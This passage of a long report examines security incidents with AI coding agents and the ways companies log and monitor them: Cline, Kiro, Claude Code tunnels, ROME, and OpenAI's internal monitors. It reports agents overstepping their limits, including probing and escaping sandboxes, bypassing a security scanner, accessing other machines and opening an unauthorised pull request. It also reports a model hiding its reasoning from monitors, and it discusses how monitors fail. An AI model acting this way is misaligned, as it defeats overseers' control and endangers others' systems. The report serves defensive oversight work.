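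Robert also suggests limiting outbound access from build machines, a layer he says people often forget. This might have helped Cline, because Bargury found signs that the intruder sent the stolen credentials to an outside server. However, the build machines had to reach GitHub and npm, where outsiders can also have accounts. Once the token was stolen, no network rule at Cline could stop someone from using it elsewhere.

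None of this would have changed the Kiro incident, in which no outsider's text played any reported part.

### Short-lived credentials limited to one task

A long-lived token works for anyone who holds it until somebody revokes it. Automated jobs can instead use OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. npm calls its version trusted publishing. When a release job starts, GitHub issues a signed statement identifying the project and job. npm checks the signature, compares the details with the publisher that the maintainers registered, and accepts a short-lived credential, so the job doesn't need a permanent token.

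At Cline, the intruder probably stole the token by early February and used it on the 17th. A credential that expired within minutes or hours would have been useless by then. Metadata from npm shows that Cline had already set up trusted publishing, but as far as Plate could tell, the company still allowed publishing with a long-lived token. npm was phasing out such tokens at the time. In December, GitHub announced in *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) that it had revoked npm's classic tokens and that login sessions now lasted two hours, yet Cline's token still worked ten weeks later.

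grith claims that the move to OIDC alone would have prevented the attack. That is true of a token used two weeks after its theft, provided the old route is closed. It is not true of malicious code inside the release job, which could use the fresh credential while the job is running. Cline therefore also needed to separate the caches.

Most of the difficulty is in the set-up. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that only the build service can identify the temporary machine it has just created, so everyone else has to rely on that identification. This gives the customer at least two more settings to get right. The mistake Robert sees most often in audits is an AWS rule so broad that it accepts jobs from anywhere in the organisation.

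Long-lived tokens can create much more work when something goes wrong. The software company Cloudsmith describes one engineering team's response to a breach at its build service. The team found more than 14,000 stored values, about 5,000 of them long-lived secrets, and 30 to 40 engineers spent weeks replacing them.

If Kiro's credential had been limited to its task, letting the agent change the service's settings but not delete its environment, the delete command would have failed and the engineer would have had to decide what to do. An expiry time would have made no difference, because the agent acted during the task it had been given. Hiding the token behind a proxy would not have stopped the deletion either. Narrow permissions are difficult to set because somebody must work out in advance which ones a task needs. If they allow too little, the agent keeps failing and engineers will be tempted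 to hand over their own access.

### Separate identities for the agent and the engineer

Amazon's employees said the agent inherited the engineer's permissions. An engineer may need the right to delete a live system two or three times a year, but an agent with the same login has that right in every session. If the agent has its own account, the company can give that account fewer permissions, suspend it without locking the engineer out, and see from the logs whether the agent or the engineer made a change. In the Kiro incident, a separate account with the same permissions as the engineer's would still have allowed the deletion.

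The Cline incident shows how separate identities help with detection. Cline's releases normally came from GitHub's automated publisher, but version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary organisation account. Likhith lists this change first among the signs that led StepSecurity to flag the release. If Cline had used the same account for automated and manual releases, there would have been no change to notice. Version 2.3.0 also lacked the signed record of where and how it had been built.

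Limiting agents' authority adds administrative work. Every agent needs an owner, a set of permissions and a date for reviewing whether it still needs those permissions. The company must also stop engineers from lending agents their own logins, even though doing so is usually the quickest way to unblock a task. Shared credentials also come up in the OpenAI and Hugging Face case.

### Separate test and production systems

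If Kiro had worked on a test copy of Cost Explorer, deleting and recreating the environment would only have caused a delay. The engineers could then have examined the result and applied it to the live service through the normal release process. This only protects the live service if the agent's credentials for the test copy don't work in production.

Running a second copy of the system costs money, and someone has to keep it similar enough to the real one for the tests to be useful. The copy also helps less with faults that appear only under real traffic. For those, a company can give the agent read-only access to the live system and have it propose a repair, which a person then carries out.

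Khan recommended the same separation for Cline's releases. Nightly versions would have their own package name and publishing account, so anyone who stole the nightly job's token could publish only to people who had chosen to test unfinished software. Existing testers would have to switch to the new package and Cline would have to manage more accounts, which seems a small burden for a tool with millions of installations.

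### A second person for irreversible changes

Amazon's new safeguard addresses the Kiro incident, because a colleague who saw a request to delete a live environment would probably have questioned it, especially if the request stated the effect plainly. Such requests are also rare, unlike the frequent prompts in Anthropic's study. The request should come from the system that controls access, since the agent's own summary may leave out important details.

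Cline already had such a rule. It told Khan that a maintainer had to approve production releases. But the approval was a step in Cline's own release process, and npm accepted a package from anyone with a valid token, so the intruder never needed approval. An approval rule protects a system only if the system blocks actions that haven't been approved. In December 2025, npm turned on two-factor authentication by default for new packages but left the settings of existing packages unchanged. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, but not a second person's approval.

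Requiring a second approval delays repairs, which matters most during an outage at night, when only one engineer is on duty. Companies therefore usually need an emergency override. Only the engineer, not the agent, should be able to use it, and each use should alert a colleague. The approval requirement can also be limited to changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting a live database or publishing a package. Cline could publish a clean version within hours, but it could not remove OpenClaw from the machines that had already installed it.

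## Tunnels opened from developers' machines, and the logs that revealed them

A coding agent can open a lasting route into a developer's computer without anything visibly going wrong, unlike the unauthorised Cline release and the Kiro outage, which both came to light within hours. In July 2026, the security software company Elastic investigated a Mac on which Claude Code, running with fewer approval prompts, had made a local service reachable from the internet and set up the connection to survive a restart. Elastic reconstructed most of the steps but couldn't establish whether the user had wanted them.

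### How a tunnel gets past a firewall

A program under development on a laptop, such as a half-finished website, often accepts connections only from the laptop itself. A tunnel makes it available to outsiders. A small program on the laptop opens and maintains a connection to a relay, a server run by the tunnel provider. The provider publishes a web address, and when somebody visits it, the relay passes the request through the open connection to the laptop and returns the reply.

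A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop a tunnel opened from a developer's laptop, because the connection starts from the laptop. According to Cloudflare, most firewalls allow outbound traffic by default, and data can flow both ways once the tunnel is up.

Developers often have good reasons to open a tunnel. Cloudflare advertises its free Quick Tunnels, which don't require an account, for sharing previews, running browser tests, receiving webhooks (automatic messages from other online services) and giving a coding agent a real web address to work with. Tunnel software on a laptop is therefore weak evidence of an attack. But even a tunnel opened for a ten-minute demonstration lets anyone who has the address try the login page. If the security team doesn't know about the tunnel, it can't check whether the application is fit for public use.

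An enforced proxy with a short allowlist would normally stop a tunnel because the relay wouldn't be on the list, but many developers' laptops have no such limit. A company can block well-known relays, but developers who need tunnels will then look for less well-known ones. Offering an approved tunnel under a company account may work better, because a connection to any other relay would then stand out.

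### What the investigators found on the Mac

Two searches led Elastic to the same machine on 23 July. One began with a domain that had a poor reputation on VirusTotal, a service that collects security companies' verdicts on files and addresses. The other began with alerts from the machine, including one for an AI tool that had installed something to keep itself running. Earlier alerts, starting on 20 July, were mostly for tunnel and VPN programs, which also have ordinary uses, and for programs that AI tools had started.

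The process records for 23 July showed Claude Code starting shells, which started other programs. One command waited until a login page at a public tunnel address responded, logged in with a username and password, and retrieved a summary of spending figures. The session also ran Cloudflare's tunnel program, and security software flagged a program from ngrok, another tunnel provider, in the project folder.

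The agent then created several LaunchAgents, entries that make macOS start a program when the user logs in. They were for the application's server, its tunnels and a watchdog that checked every 60 seconds that the public address still worked. By default, Claude Code's sandbox would have stopped a command from creating these entries, because macOS keeps them outside the project folder.

Elastic describes two possible explanations. The user may have wanted remote access to a dashboard on their own computer, with the agent building and testing the connection, or somebody may have been using the agent to gain access. The repeated login attempts resembled malware contacting its controller, but a developer's test script would also retry until the server was ready. Some status messages were in Russian, which doesn't prove much either, since many developers write Russian.

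The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, because the start-up entries for the tunnels and the application's own server shared a naming pattern. An intruder could have chosen the same names, though. The user may also have wanted only part of the result, such as a quick look at the dashboard from a phone, without asking for a permanent public address.

### Four records and their blind spots

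Elastic's account relies mainly on the computer's own records of processes, files and connections, which don't include what the user typed. To answer the remaining question, a company needs several kinds of record.

| Record | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | What did the user ask for, and which tool calls followed? | What a program did after the agent started it |
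| The computer's process log | Which program started which, and what did it change? | What the user wanted |
| The proxy or network log | Which outside addresses did the machine contact, and when? | The contents of encrypted traffic, and who visited through a relay |
| The audit log of the service reached | Which account did what there? | What happened on the developer's machine |

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding model that a team trained on Alibaba's cloud. Early one morning, the cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the violations recurred across training runs with no clear pattern. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps to system records and the agent's recorded trajectories, and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was running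 code.

In one episode, the agent opened a tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address. It also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was in the task prompts, so the team, unlike Elastic, could rule out that a user had requested them. The firewall gave the first warning, but the team needed the trajectories to explain it.

A transcript can still be incomplete. According to Anthropic, the events that Claude Code exports leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls by default. They do show whether a person, a saved rule or a hook approved each call, but a developer who has switched off approval prompts hasn't considered each action. If the company records prompts and commands but not tool results, investigators also can't see a hostile web page that influenced the agent.

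After a restart, macOS starts the tunnel, so the process log no longer shows Claude Code as the program behind it. Elastic saw ngrok running first under a shell and later under the macOS service that handles start-up entries. To trace the tunnel back to the agent, an investigator needs the older record of what created the start-up entry.

GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* is a good model for the audit log. GitHub marks actions taken by agents and records who initiated them and the agent's session identifier. The security company Cantina notes that this log omits prompts that users type on their own machines. If a developer opens a free tunnel that needs no account, the developer's company may have no provider log to consult. The exposed application's own login records would then be the best evidence of who used it.

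### Joining the records

Claude Code attaches a session identifier to each event it exports. It also provides an identifier for everything that follows from one prompt and another for each tool call. An investigator who finds a suspicious command can use these to retrieve the request that led to it and the actions before and after it.

However, no single identifier appears in all four records, because the operating system and the network don't normally record Claude Code's session ID. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi matches the agent's events to the process log by time and machine.

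This method needs accurate clocks and the machine's name, which Claude Code's events omit unless an administrator adds it. If two agents work on the same laptop at once, the investigator may also have to compare the text of the commands. With a test feature, Claude Code passes an identifier to the commands it starts. This would make the match exact, but only for programs that record the identifier.

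Niemi sorts the events by a counter that rises through the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, that counter resets when the program restarts, so investigators should sort by timestamp and use the counter only to break ties.

### Keeping the records where the agent can't change them

An agent that runs under the developer's account can usually change any file the developer can change, including logs. An overeager agent might delete logs to free disk space. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warns that an attacker could use a compromised agent to alter them.

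The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual (September 2026)* requires organisations to send logs to a central store as soon as possible and to protect them from unauthorised changes and deletion. Once a copy has left the laptop, the agent can't edit it without access to the store, so the laptop should hold no credential that can delete or rewrite stored records. WorkOS, a company that sells login and audit-log software, keeps its full-access keys off laptops and identifies each laptop by a device certificate instead.

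Storing logs centrally doesn't help if the laptop stops sending them. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a system the company built to record what the Cursor agent does on employees' machines. The system collected events from more than 1,100 machines in about two months. During the rollout, the deployment software reported success, but the machines sent nothing because Cursor had to restart to load the new settings.

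A developer with administrator rights can also remove the collector. Elastic therefore calls its system tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, since tampering shows up as an active machine that has stopped sending events. Elastic recommends comparing the machines that send events with a separate inventory of machines that have the agent installed.

Administrators can set Claude Code's log destination centrally so that developers can't redirect the logs. Anthropic's documentation shows that they also need to lock the export setting for each kind of record, since a developer's settings, or even those of a downloaded project, could otherwise turn the export off.

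### Secrets, privacy and how long to keep records

Elastic's collector for Cursor records commands, file paths and tool names. Elastic says the collector doesn't record prompts, model responses or file contents. Only a small team can read the data. Before the rollout, Elastic published an internal page explaining what it would collect and why, and staff didn't object to the idea.

A log that leaves out conversations can still contain secrets. On the Mac in the tunnel case, the password was part of a command, so a log of commands would have captured it. Anthropic warns that detailed tool logs can contain the same sensitive content as the session and recommends turning them on only if the system that receives them is approved to hold that content.

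WorkOS limits the exposure by storing hashes and short previews of prompts and tool inputs. A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a text. An investigator can use it to check whether a text they already have matches the record, but can't read the original from it. A preview can still include a password, and somebody can recover a short text by hashing guesses until one matches. Hashes alone would have been little help in the tunnel case, because the investigators needed to know what the user had asked for.

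The Australian manual requires organisations to keep logs searchable for at least 12 months. GitHub's view of agent activity covers only 180 days, so a company following the manual would have to copy those records elsewhere. Keeping full transcripts that long is harder to justify, because a year of them would contain many passwords and a lot of private code.

A reasonable compromise is to keep process, network and tool-call records for 12 months, with secrets removed from the commands, and to keep full transcripts for a few weeks. Investigators can preserve a transcript as soon as an alert points to its session. But if a tunnel goes unnoticed for two months, the record of why the agent opened it may be gone.

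### Telling the agent's work from the developer's

Elastic says security software on a laptop can't readily distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's, because both run under the same account in programs the developer started. The process log can show that a command came from Claude Code, but that doesn't make the command suspicious. One of Elastic's rules triggers whenever an AI tool starts another program, so it picks up routine commands such as `git status`.

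The same rule detected Claude Code reading its own login token from the Mac's keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Claude Code's documentation describes this as normal. In a separate case, security software blocked a Cursor session's attempt to extract the keychain's contents, apparently to find credentials for the project-management service Linear and for MCP servers. Analysts couldn't distinguish the two cases from an alert that read only "AI tool accessed the keychain", so they need to see which item the program requested.

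Elastic recommends treating the frequent alerts about ordinary child processes as background and giving urgent attention only to outcomes such as exposed credentials, tunnels and programs that restart themselves. No single rule covered the whole sequence on the Mac, so the analyst has to group events by session. Elastic also warns against automatically closing an alert just because the parent program is a trusted coding agent.

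Knowing what is normal for a machine also reduces false alarms. Agents often read files that contain credentials because connection settings are stored there. If a machine usually shows about four such reads a day, Elastic suggests investigating 20 such reads in an hour from outside the project. Rarity alone is a poor test, because Elastic's staff used more than 300 MCP servers and 86% of them had only one or two users each. Alerts for every unusual server would mostly flag ordinary work.

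The volume of agent logs is a problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the logs as large, repetitive and loosely structured, and recommend recording tool use in a form people can read. Models can read some of the logs, as they do in OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents.

### One alert from first signal to decision

Suppose a company keeps all four records and receives an alert from the Mac that Claude Code has installed a program that starts automatically.

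1. The analyst checks the process log to see what the entry starts. A local test database could wait, but this entry keeps a tunnel open, so the case is urgent whoever wanted it.
2. The network log shows whether the connection to the relay is still open and, if it records volume, how much data has passed through. It doesn't identify the visitors.
3. The analyst saves the relevant records, disables the start-up entries and closes the tunnel. Closing the tunnel alone might not be enough, because the watchdog could reopen it. If the tunnel was legitimate, the developer loses a little time.
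4. Using the machine's name and the time, the analyst finds the session in the agent's records and reads what the user requested and how the tool calls were approved.
5. The application's login records show whether anyone used the public address apart from the agent and the developer. The analyst also asks the developer directly.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The developer asked for lasting public access, and every login has an explanation | Treat it as a policy problem and move the service to an approved tunnel |
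| The developer asked for something narrower, such as a brief preview | Record that the agent exceeded its task, and restore approval prompts or turn on the sandbox |
| Nobody asked for the tunnel, or a login has no explanation | Treat it as a possible intrusion, isolate the machine, replace its credentials and look for what directed the agent |

The company should always change the application's password, because it appeared in a command that the logs may have stored. If the transcript is missing and the developer can't explain the tunnel, the analyst should record both explanations, as Elastic advises, but respond as if an intruder might have had access. The case should also have a named owner until it is closed, because people can see an alert and still not respond, as happened with OpenAI and Hugging Face.

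## OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes how the company checks the coding agents that its own staff use. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. In a coding agent, it often means finishing the task in a way that was forbidden. At OpenAI, a model reads the record of each session, including the conversation, and raises an alert if the agent seems to have acted against the wishes of its user or the company. The analysts who examined the Mac with the tunnel had alerts about programs and files, but not the conversation that might have explained them.

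### What the monitor reads

In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of OpenAI's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including the conversation, the tool calls and the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers).

The chain of thought can help explain an ambiguous command. For example, an agent that opens a file of passwords may be looking up a database address or searching for a way around a restriction, and sometimes only its reasoning shows which.

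Unlike Claude Code's automated reviewer, OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's explanations and tool results. This gives it more evidence, but text from the agent or a hostile web page could also mislead it.

One critic objected that if OpenAI's newest model began to scheme, a monitor built on the same model might collude by not reporting it. A developer of the system replied that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure such collusion, but that the strongest models are currently the best monitors. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees comes from agents fixated on completing their task or appearing to complete it. Several monitors, including older models, also read each trajectory (the full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one task).

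A separate monitor is a good safeguard against overeager agents, because it isn't trying to complete the task it reviews. It is less reassuring against a model that hides its own goals, since a monitor built on an older model from the same company may share some of that model's flaws and be easier to fool.

### Coverage and hand-over to people

OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups that the system didn't yet cover, and OpenAI was working to include them. This unmonitored traffic could be riskier than average, because an environment that one researcher built for a special purpose may also have unusual permissions.

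The monitor grades its findings by severity, and OpenAI sends the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious forms of misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently works towards a hidden goal. Moderate-severity alerts go to members of two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. A case may need both kinds of expertise, one to work out why the model acted as it did and the other to check whether any data or systems are at risk.

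### Five months of alerts

SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's own testers had deliberately provoked the behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

The behaviour OpenAI found included attempts to upload files to the public internet and to work around restrictions. OpenAI said its models could be too eager to get past a restriction to achieve the user's goal, especially when the request accidentally encouraged them to. The company had found no real cases of sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

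Severity can be hard to grade because an accurate record of what an agent wrote may not show why it wrote it. In one case, an agent was asked hundreds of times what time it was, apparently by an automated loop. It began to answer with text that resembled a prompt injection aimed at the user, including a demand to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt, but some outside readers suspected that the model was trying to make the questions stop. The top severity level is for behaviour such as scheming, so the absence of alerts at that level partly reflects judgements about motive.

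If "tens of millions" of trajectories means between 20 and 90 million, roughly 1 to 5 in every 100,000 triggered a moderate alert. Over five months, 1,000 alerts is about seven a day, which a small team could examine properly.

That rate doesn't show how often the agents misbehaved, because it includes deliberate tests and false alarms and leaves out an unknown number of cases the monitor missed. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alerts came from testers and half of the other 400 were false alarms, leaving 200 real cases. If the monitor caught only one real case in ten, the agents would have misbehaved 2,000 times, twice the number of alerts.

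The rate counts a two-minute formatting job and a day of work on a live system as one trajectory each, so many short, harmless jobs would lower it without making the long ones any safer. The count of moderate alerts also leaves out anything the monitor graded lower. If unmonitored sessions were about as long as the others, the 0.1% without coverage would be 50,000 of the 50 million trajectories.

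Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions would help, but finding rare misbehaviour this way requires an enormous sample. If people read 10,000 sessions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of misbehaviour could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, at least six times the alert rate. Planting known misbehaviour in test sessions and counting how much the monitor catches is a much easier way to estimate what it misses, provided the planted cases resemble real ones.

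### Why matching employees' reports is a weak test

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor worked was that it had flagged every interaction employees reported through internal channels, along with others they hadn't reported. The reports didn't depend on the monitor, so if it had missed many of the reported interactions, OpenAI would have known it was unreliable.

However, employees can report only what they notice. They would probably complain if an agent deleted the wrong folder, but not if it quietly read a file it shouldn't. One critic called employee reports a low bar and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against behaviour designed to escape detection. Without such tests, the critic argued, low counts could mean either that the monitor was robust or that nobody had challenged it hard enough.

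The developer replied that the model itself would have to come up with such an attack. OpenAI's models were easy to monitor at the time and seemed unable to control their chain of thought, so the monitor should catch a model while it was still considering or planning the attack. The developer also said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks had become a high priority. This position was reasonable in March, but it depended on later models continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning.

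### The limit of review after the fact

The March system reviewed sessions after they had ended. If an agent leaked a password ten minutes into a six-hour session, and a person saw the alert half an hour after the session ended, more than six hours would have passed since the leak. Somebody could already have used the password.

SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that faster review would make the system more useful for security and could eventually let it check actions before they run, as Claude Code's automated reviewer already does. If a thorough review of each tool call took 20 seconds, a task with 300 calls would take an extra 100 minutes. A company can reduce the delay by using a faster, less capable reviewer or by checking only risky actions, but either choice will miss more problems.

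Review at the end works worst for agents that run for days, and OpenAI was already testing one.

### The model that was told to report only in Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited access to the model and monitored its use. It published the account several weeks after it had begun to restore access.

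In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significantly better way to lower the learning rate during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in Slack, but the speedrun's instructions are to submit results through a GitHub pull request, and the model followed those instead.

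OpenAI had set up the sandbox to block outside access, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a public pull request. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task when the sandbox blocked them.

No attacker was involved, and the speedrun's instructions were sensible for ordinary entrants. The model had two conflicting instructions and prioritized the wrong one, which might have been an honest mistake. But the model continued even after the sandbox gave it a second, clear sign that OpenAI didn't want it to contact GitHub.

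OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting submissions cite it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced during an outside evaluation. The leak of a training method did little harm, but a leak of customers' data would have been just as irreversible.

Persistence makes an agent much more likely to exploit a small weakness. If each attempt to get past a control has one chance in a thousand of succeeding, an agent that stops after three attempts will succeed about 0.3% of the time. An agent that makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. An unchanged sandbox that contained every earlier model may therefore fail to contain a more persistent one.

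### Judging one action at a time

In another case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve those solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model later got past the scanner. It stated its intention openly, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

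OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Many safety controls check one action at a time and block it, allow it or prompt the user. The table illustrates the problem with a simplified version of the speedrun case.

| Step | Judged alone | Judged with the earlier record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the speedrun's instructions | Routine | They conflict with the instruction to use only Slack |
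| It tries to contact GitHub and fails | A common network error | The sandbox is enforcing a limit that OpenAI chose |
| It examines its environment | Ordinary troubleshooting | It is looking for a way past that limit |
| It opens a pull request | The normal end of a coding task | It publishes results that OpenAI wanted kept inside the company |

None of the four steps would be suspicious in a different session. The last one is wrong because it violates an instruction that the user may have given hours earlier. A reviewer that sees this instruction can still miss the pattern if it is asked only whether the next command is dangerous.

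### What monitoring the whole trajectory adds

Before restoring access, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. Unlike the March system, it can intervene during the session by pausing the work and alerting the user, who examines the record and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

Rereading an agent's whole record at every check takes a lot of compute. In a session of 1,000 steps, a monitor that checks after every step reads about 500,000 steps in total. Checking every 50 steps reduces the total to 10,500, but the agent can then take up to 49 more steps before the next check. Monitoring the whole record therefore works best alongside a quick check of individual actions, which can stop an obviously destructive command immediately.

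The pause also depends on the judgement of the user, who wants the task finished and may be inclined to dismiss the alert, especially after several false ones. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. An alert that shows the user's original restriction next to the actions that seem to break it would be much easier to judge than one that shows only a command. Somebody other than the user should decide serious cases.

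### What changed before access was restored

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of these incidents. Besides adding the new monitor, it made three changes. It turned the failures into new evaluations, and found that improvements on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because it had found that its models got worse at this as sessions went on. It also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

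The training addresses a likely cause of the Slack case, since an agent can't follow a restriction it has lost track of. It would have done less to prevent the private solutions case, where the model recognized it was bypassing a control.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replay was inexact because a model may choose differently each time and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly. The test also used known failures, so it provides little evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

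OpenAI gives three examples of what the safeguards missed:

- The model started a second Codex session with looser safety settings than it needed.
- While looking for a missing resource, the model logged in to other machines assigned to the same user, then tried without success to enter machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands stopped responding, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine. The command timed out before it ran.

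The last two cases had minor consequences largely because something else stopped them. With broader permissions, the model could have entered colleagues' machines, and a command that ended every process could have destroyed hours of work. Grading severity by outcome will therefore understate the problem for a company with weaker access controls than OpenAI's.

In July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since it had begun to restore access. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon saw the company's withdrawal of a popular system as a good sign for safety, since it hurt OpenAI's own research somewhat. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but regretted that such a step counted as good news. Mowshowitz warned that learning from incidents works only if developers find the underlying problem, and that a company that patches one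 symptom after another is setting itself up for a disaster later.

The memory training is the best evidence that OpenAI looked for a cause. The new evaluations could also be evidence of this if they test the model's general tendency to work around blocks, but not if they test only the particular blocks it has already bypassed.

### Extending the monitor to training runs

The 99.9% figure from March applied to coding agents that staff used at work. Models also run code and call tools during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. ROME, the coding model trained on Alibaba's cloud, opened its tunnel during this kind of training, so a company that monitors only finished models can miss serious behaviour.

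In October, the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), which describes a three-week outside test of the monitoring system. The test focused on how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could subvert the monitoring. The paper reports several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July.

OpenAI had by then begun to change the system, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face made the work more urgent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that the company's monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run with tools. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring.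 Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, one large run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. They also required monitoring whenever GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI released in September, was used with tools.

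### Four automated layers, then people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human responders: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe is a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes internally while producing text. According to OpenAI, the probes check every token the model generates and pass possible problems to more capable and expensive systems. Those systems examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern, and it added rules for paging staff after the July intrusion.

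This arrangement limits the computing needed for monitoring, because the most demanding layers process only what the lighter ones pass on. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitored, though the share varied widely. A smaller company could do the same by using simple rules as the first layer and a strong model to review the sessions they flag.

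However, a later layer can't recover a case that an earlier one has dismissed. If each of the four layers correctly passes on 95% of the real cases it receives, only 81% will reach a person. Anthropic's two-stage reviewer has the same weakness. The early layers should therefore flag too many cases rather than too few.

In addition to using employees' reports, OpenAI tests the monitor with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. These tests largely address the March criticism. Recorded incidents show whether the monitor would catch a known problem again, simulated attacks cover problems that haven't happened yet, and audits can find ordinary failures that nobody thought to simulate.

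Deciding what to do with the alerts is also difficult. If OpenAI trained a model to avoid being flagged, the model might learn to behave better or to hide the behaviour. In the second case, the number of alerts would fall, but the monitor would be less useful. The October account treats this as a separate problem, under the heading of monitoring agents without encouraging obfuscation or evasion.

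### When the chain of thought becomes less reliable

GPT-6 Astra weakened the argument that OpenAI's developer made in March. Its model card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well its chain of thought can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that in one test, researchers told several models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded. Astra can also keep incriminating information out of its reasoning, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects it is being watched.

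Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend. He called this kind of monitoring a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and said it currently has no good substitute. Activation probes may help because they don't depend on what the model writes. The agent's tool calls also remain visible whatever it writes, but people may need its reasoning to understand why it made them.

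OpenAI reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The simplest explanation is that Astra behaves better, and it was also better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other alignment tests. But the number of flags would also fall by half if both models misbehaved equally often and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's. OpenAI would have to measure the monitor's catch rate for each model to separate the two explanations.

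The distinction matters more as OpenAI uses monitoring to judge its models as well as to protect its systems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use as one of the company's methods for measuring alignment, along with fixed evaluations and adversarial audits. OpenAI regards alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and values monitoring for the broad view it gives of what models do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats monitoring as one layer of protection alongside alignment, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. This approach is sound because a sandbox doesn't become weaker when a model's reasoning becomes harder to read.

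### What outsiders can check

Most of the figures about the monitor come from OpenAI, which also decides what counts as a serious case. In September the company introduced a voluntary system for disclosing misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports help other operators recognise similar problems, but six chosen cases can't show how common those problems are.

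In November, OpenAI arranged for outside assessments of its alignment, safeguards and monitoring by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, including periods for responsible disclosure. The most useful figure the assessors could publish would be the share of unfamiliar, realistic misbehaviour that the monitor catches for each model. Outsiders could then judge whether a fall in alerts meant that the agents were behaving better.

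## OpenAI and Hugging Face: the permitted package server that became a way out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were looking for a way to pass a cybersecurity test, and they got out through a server that OpenAI had provided for installing software packages. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Work continued after the first two, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations within days of the third.

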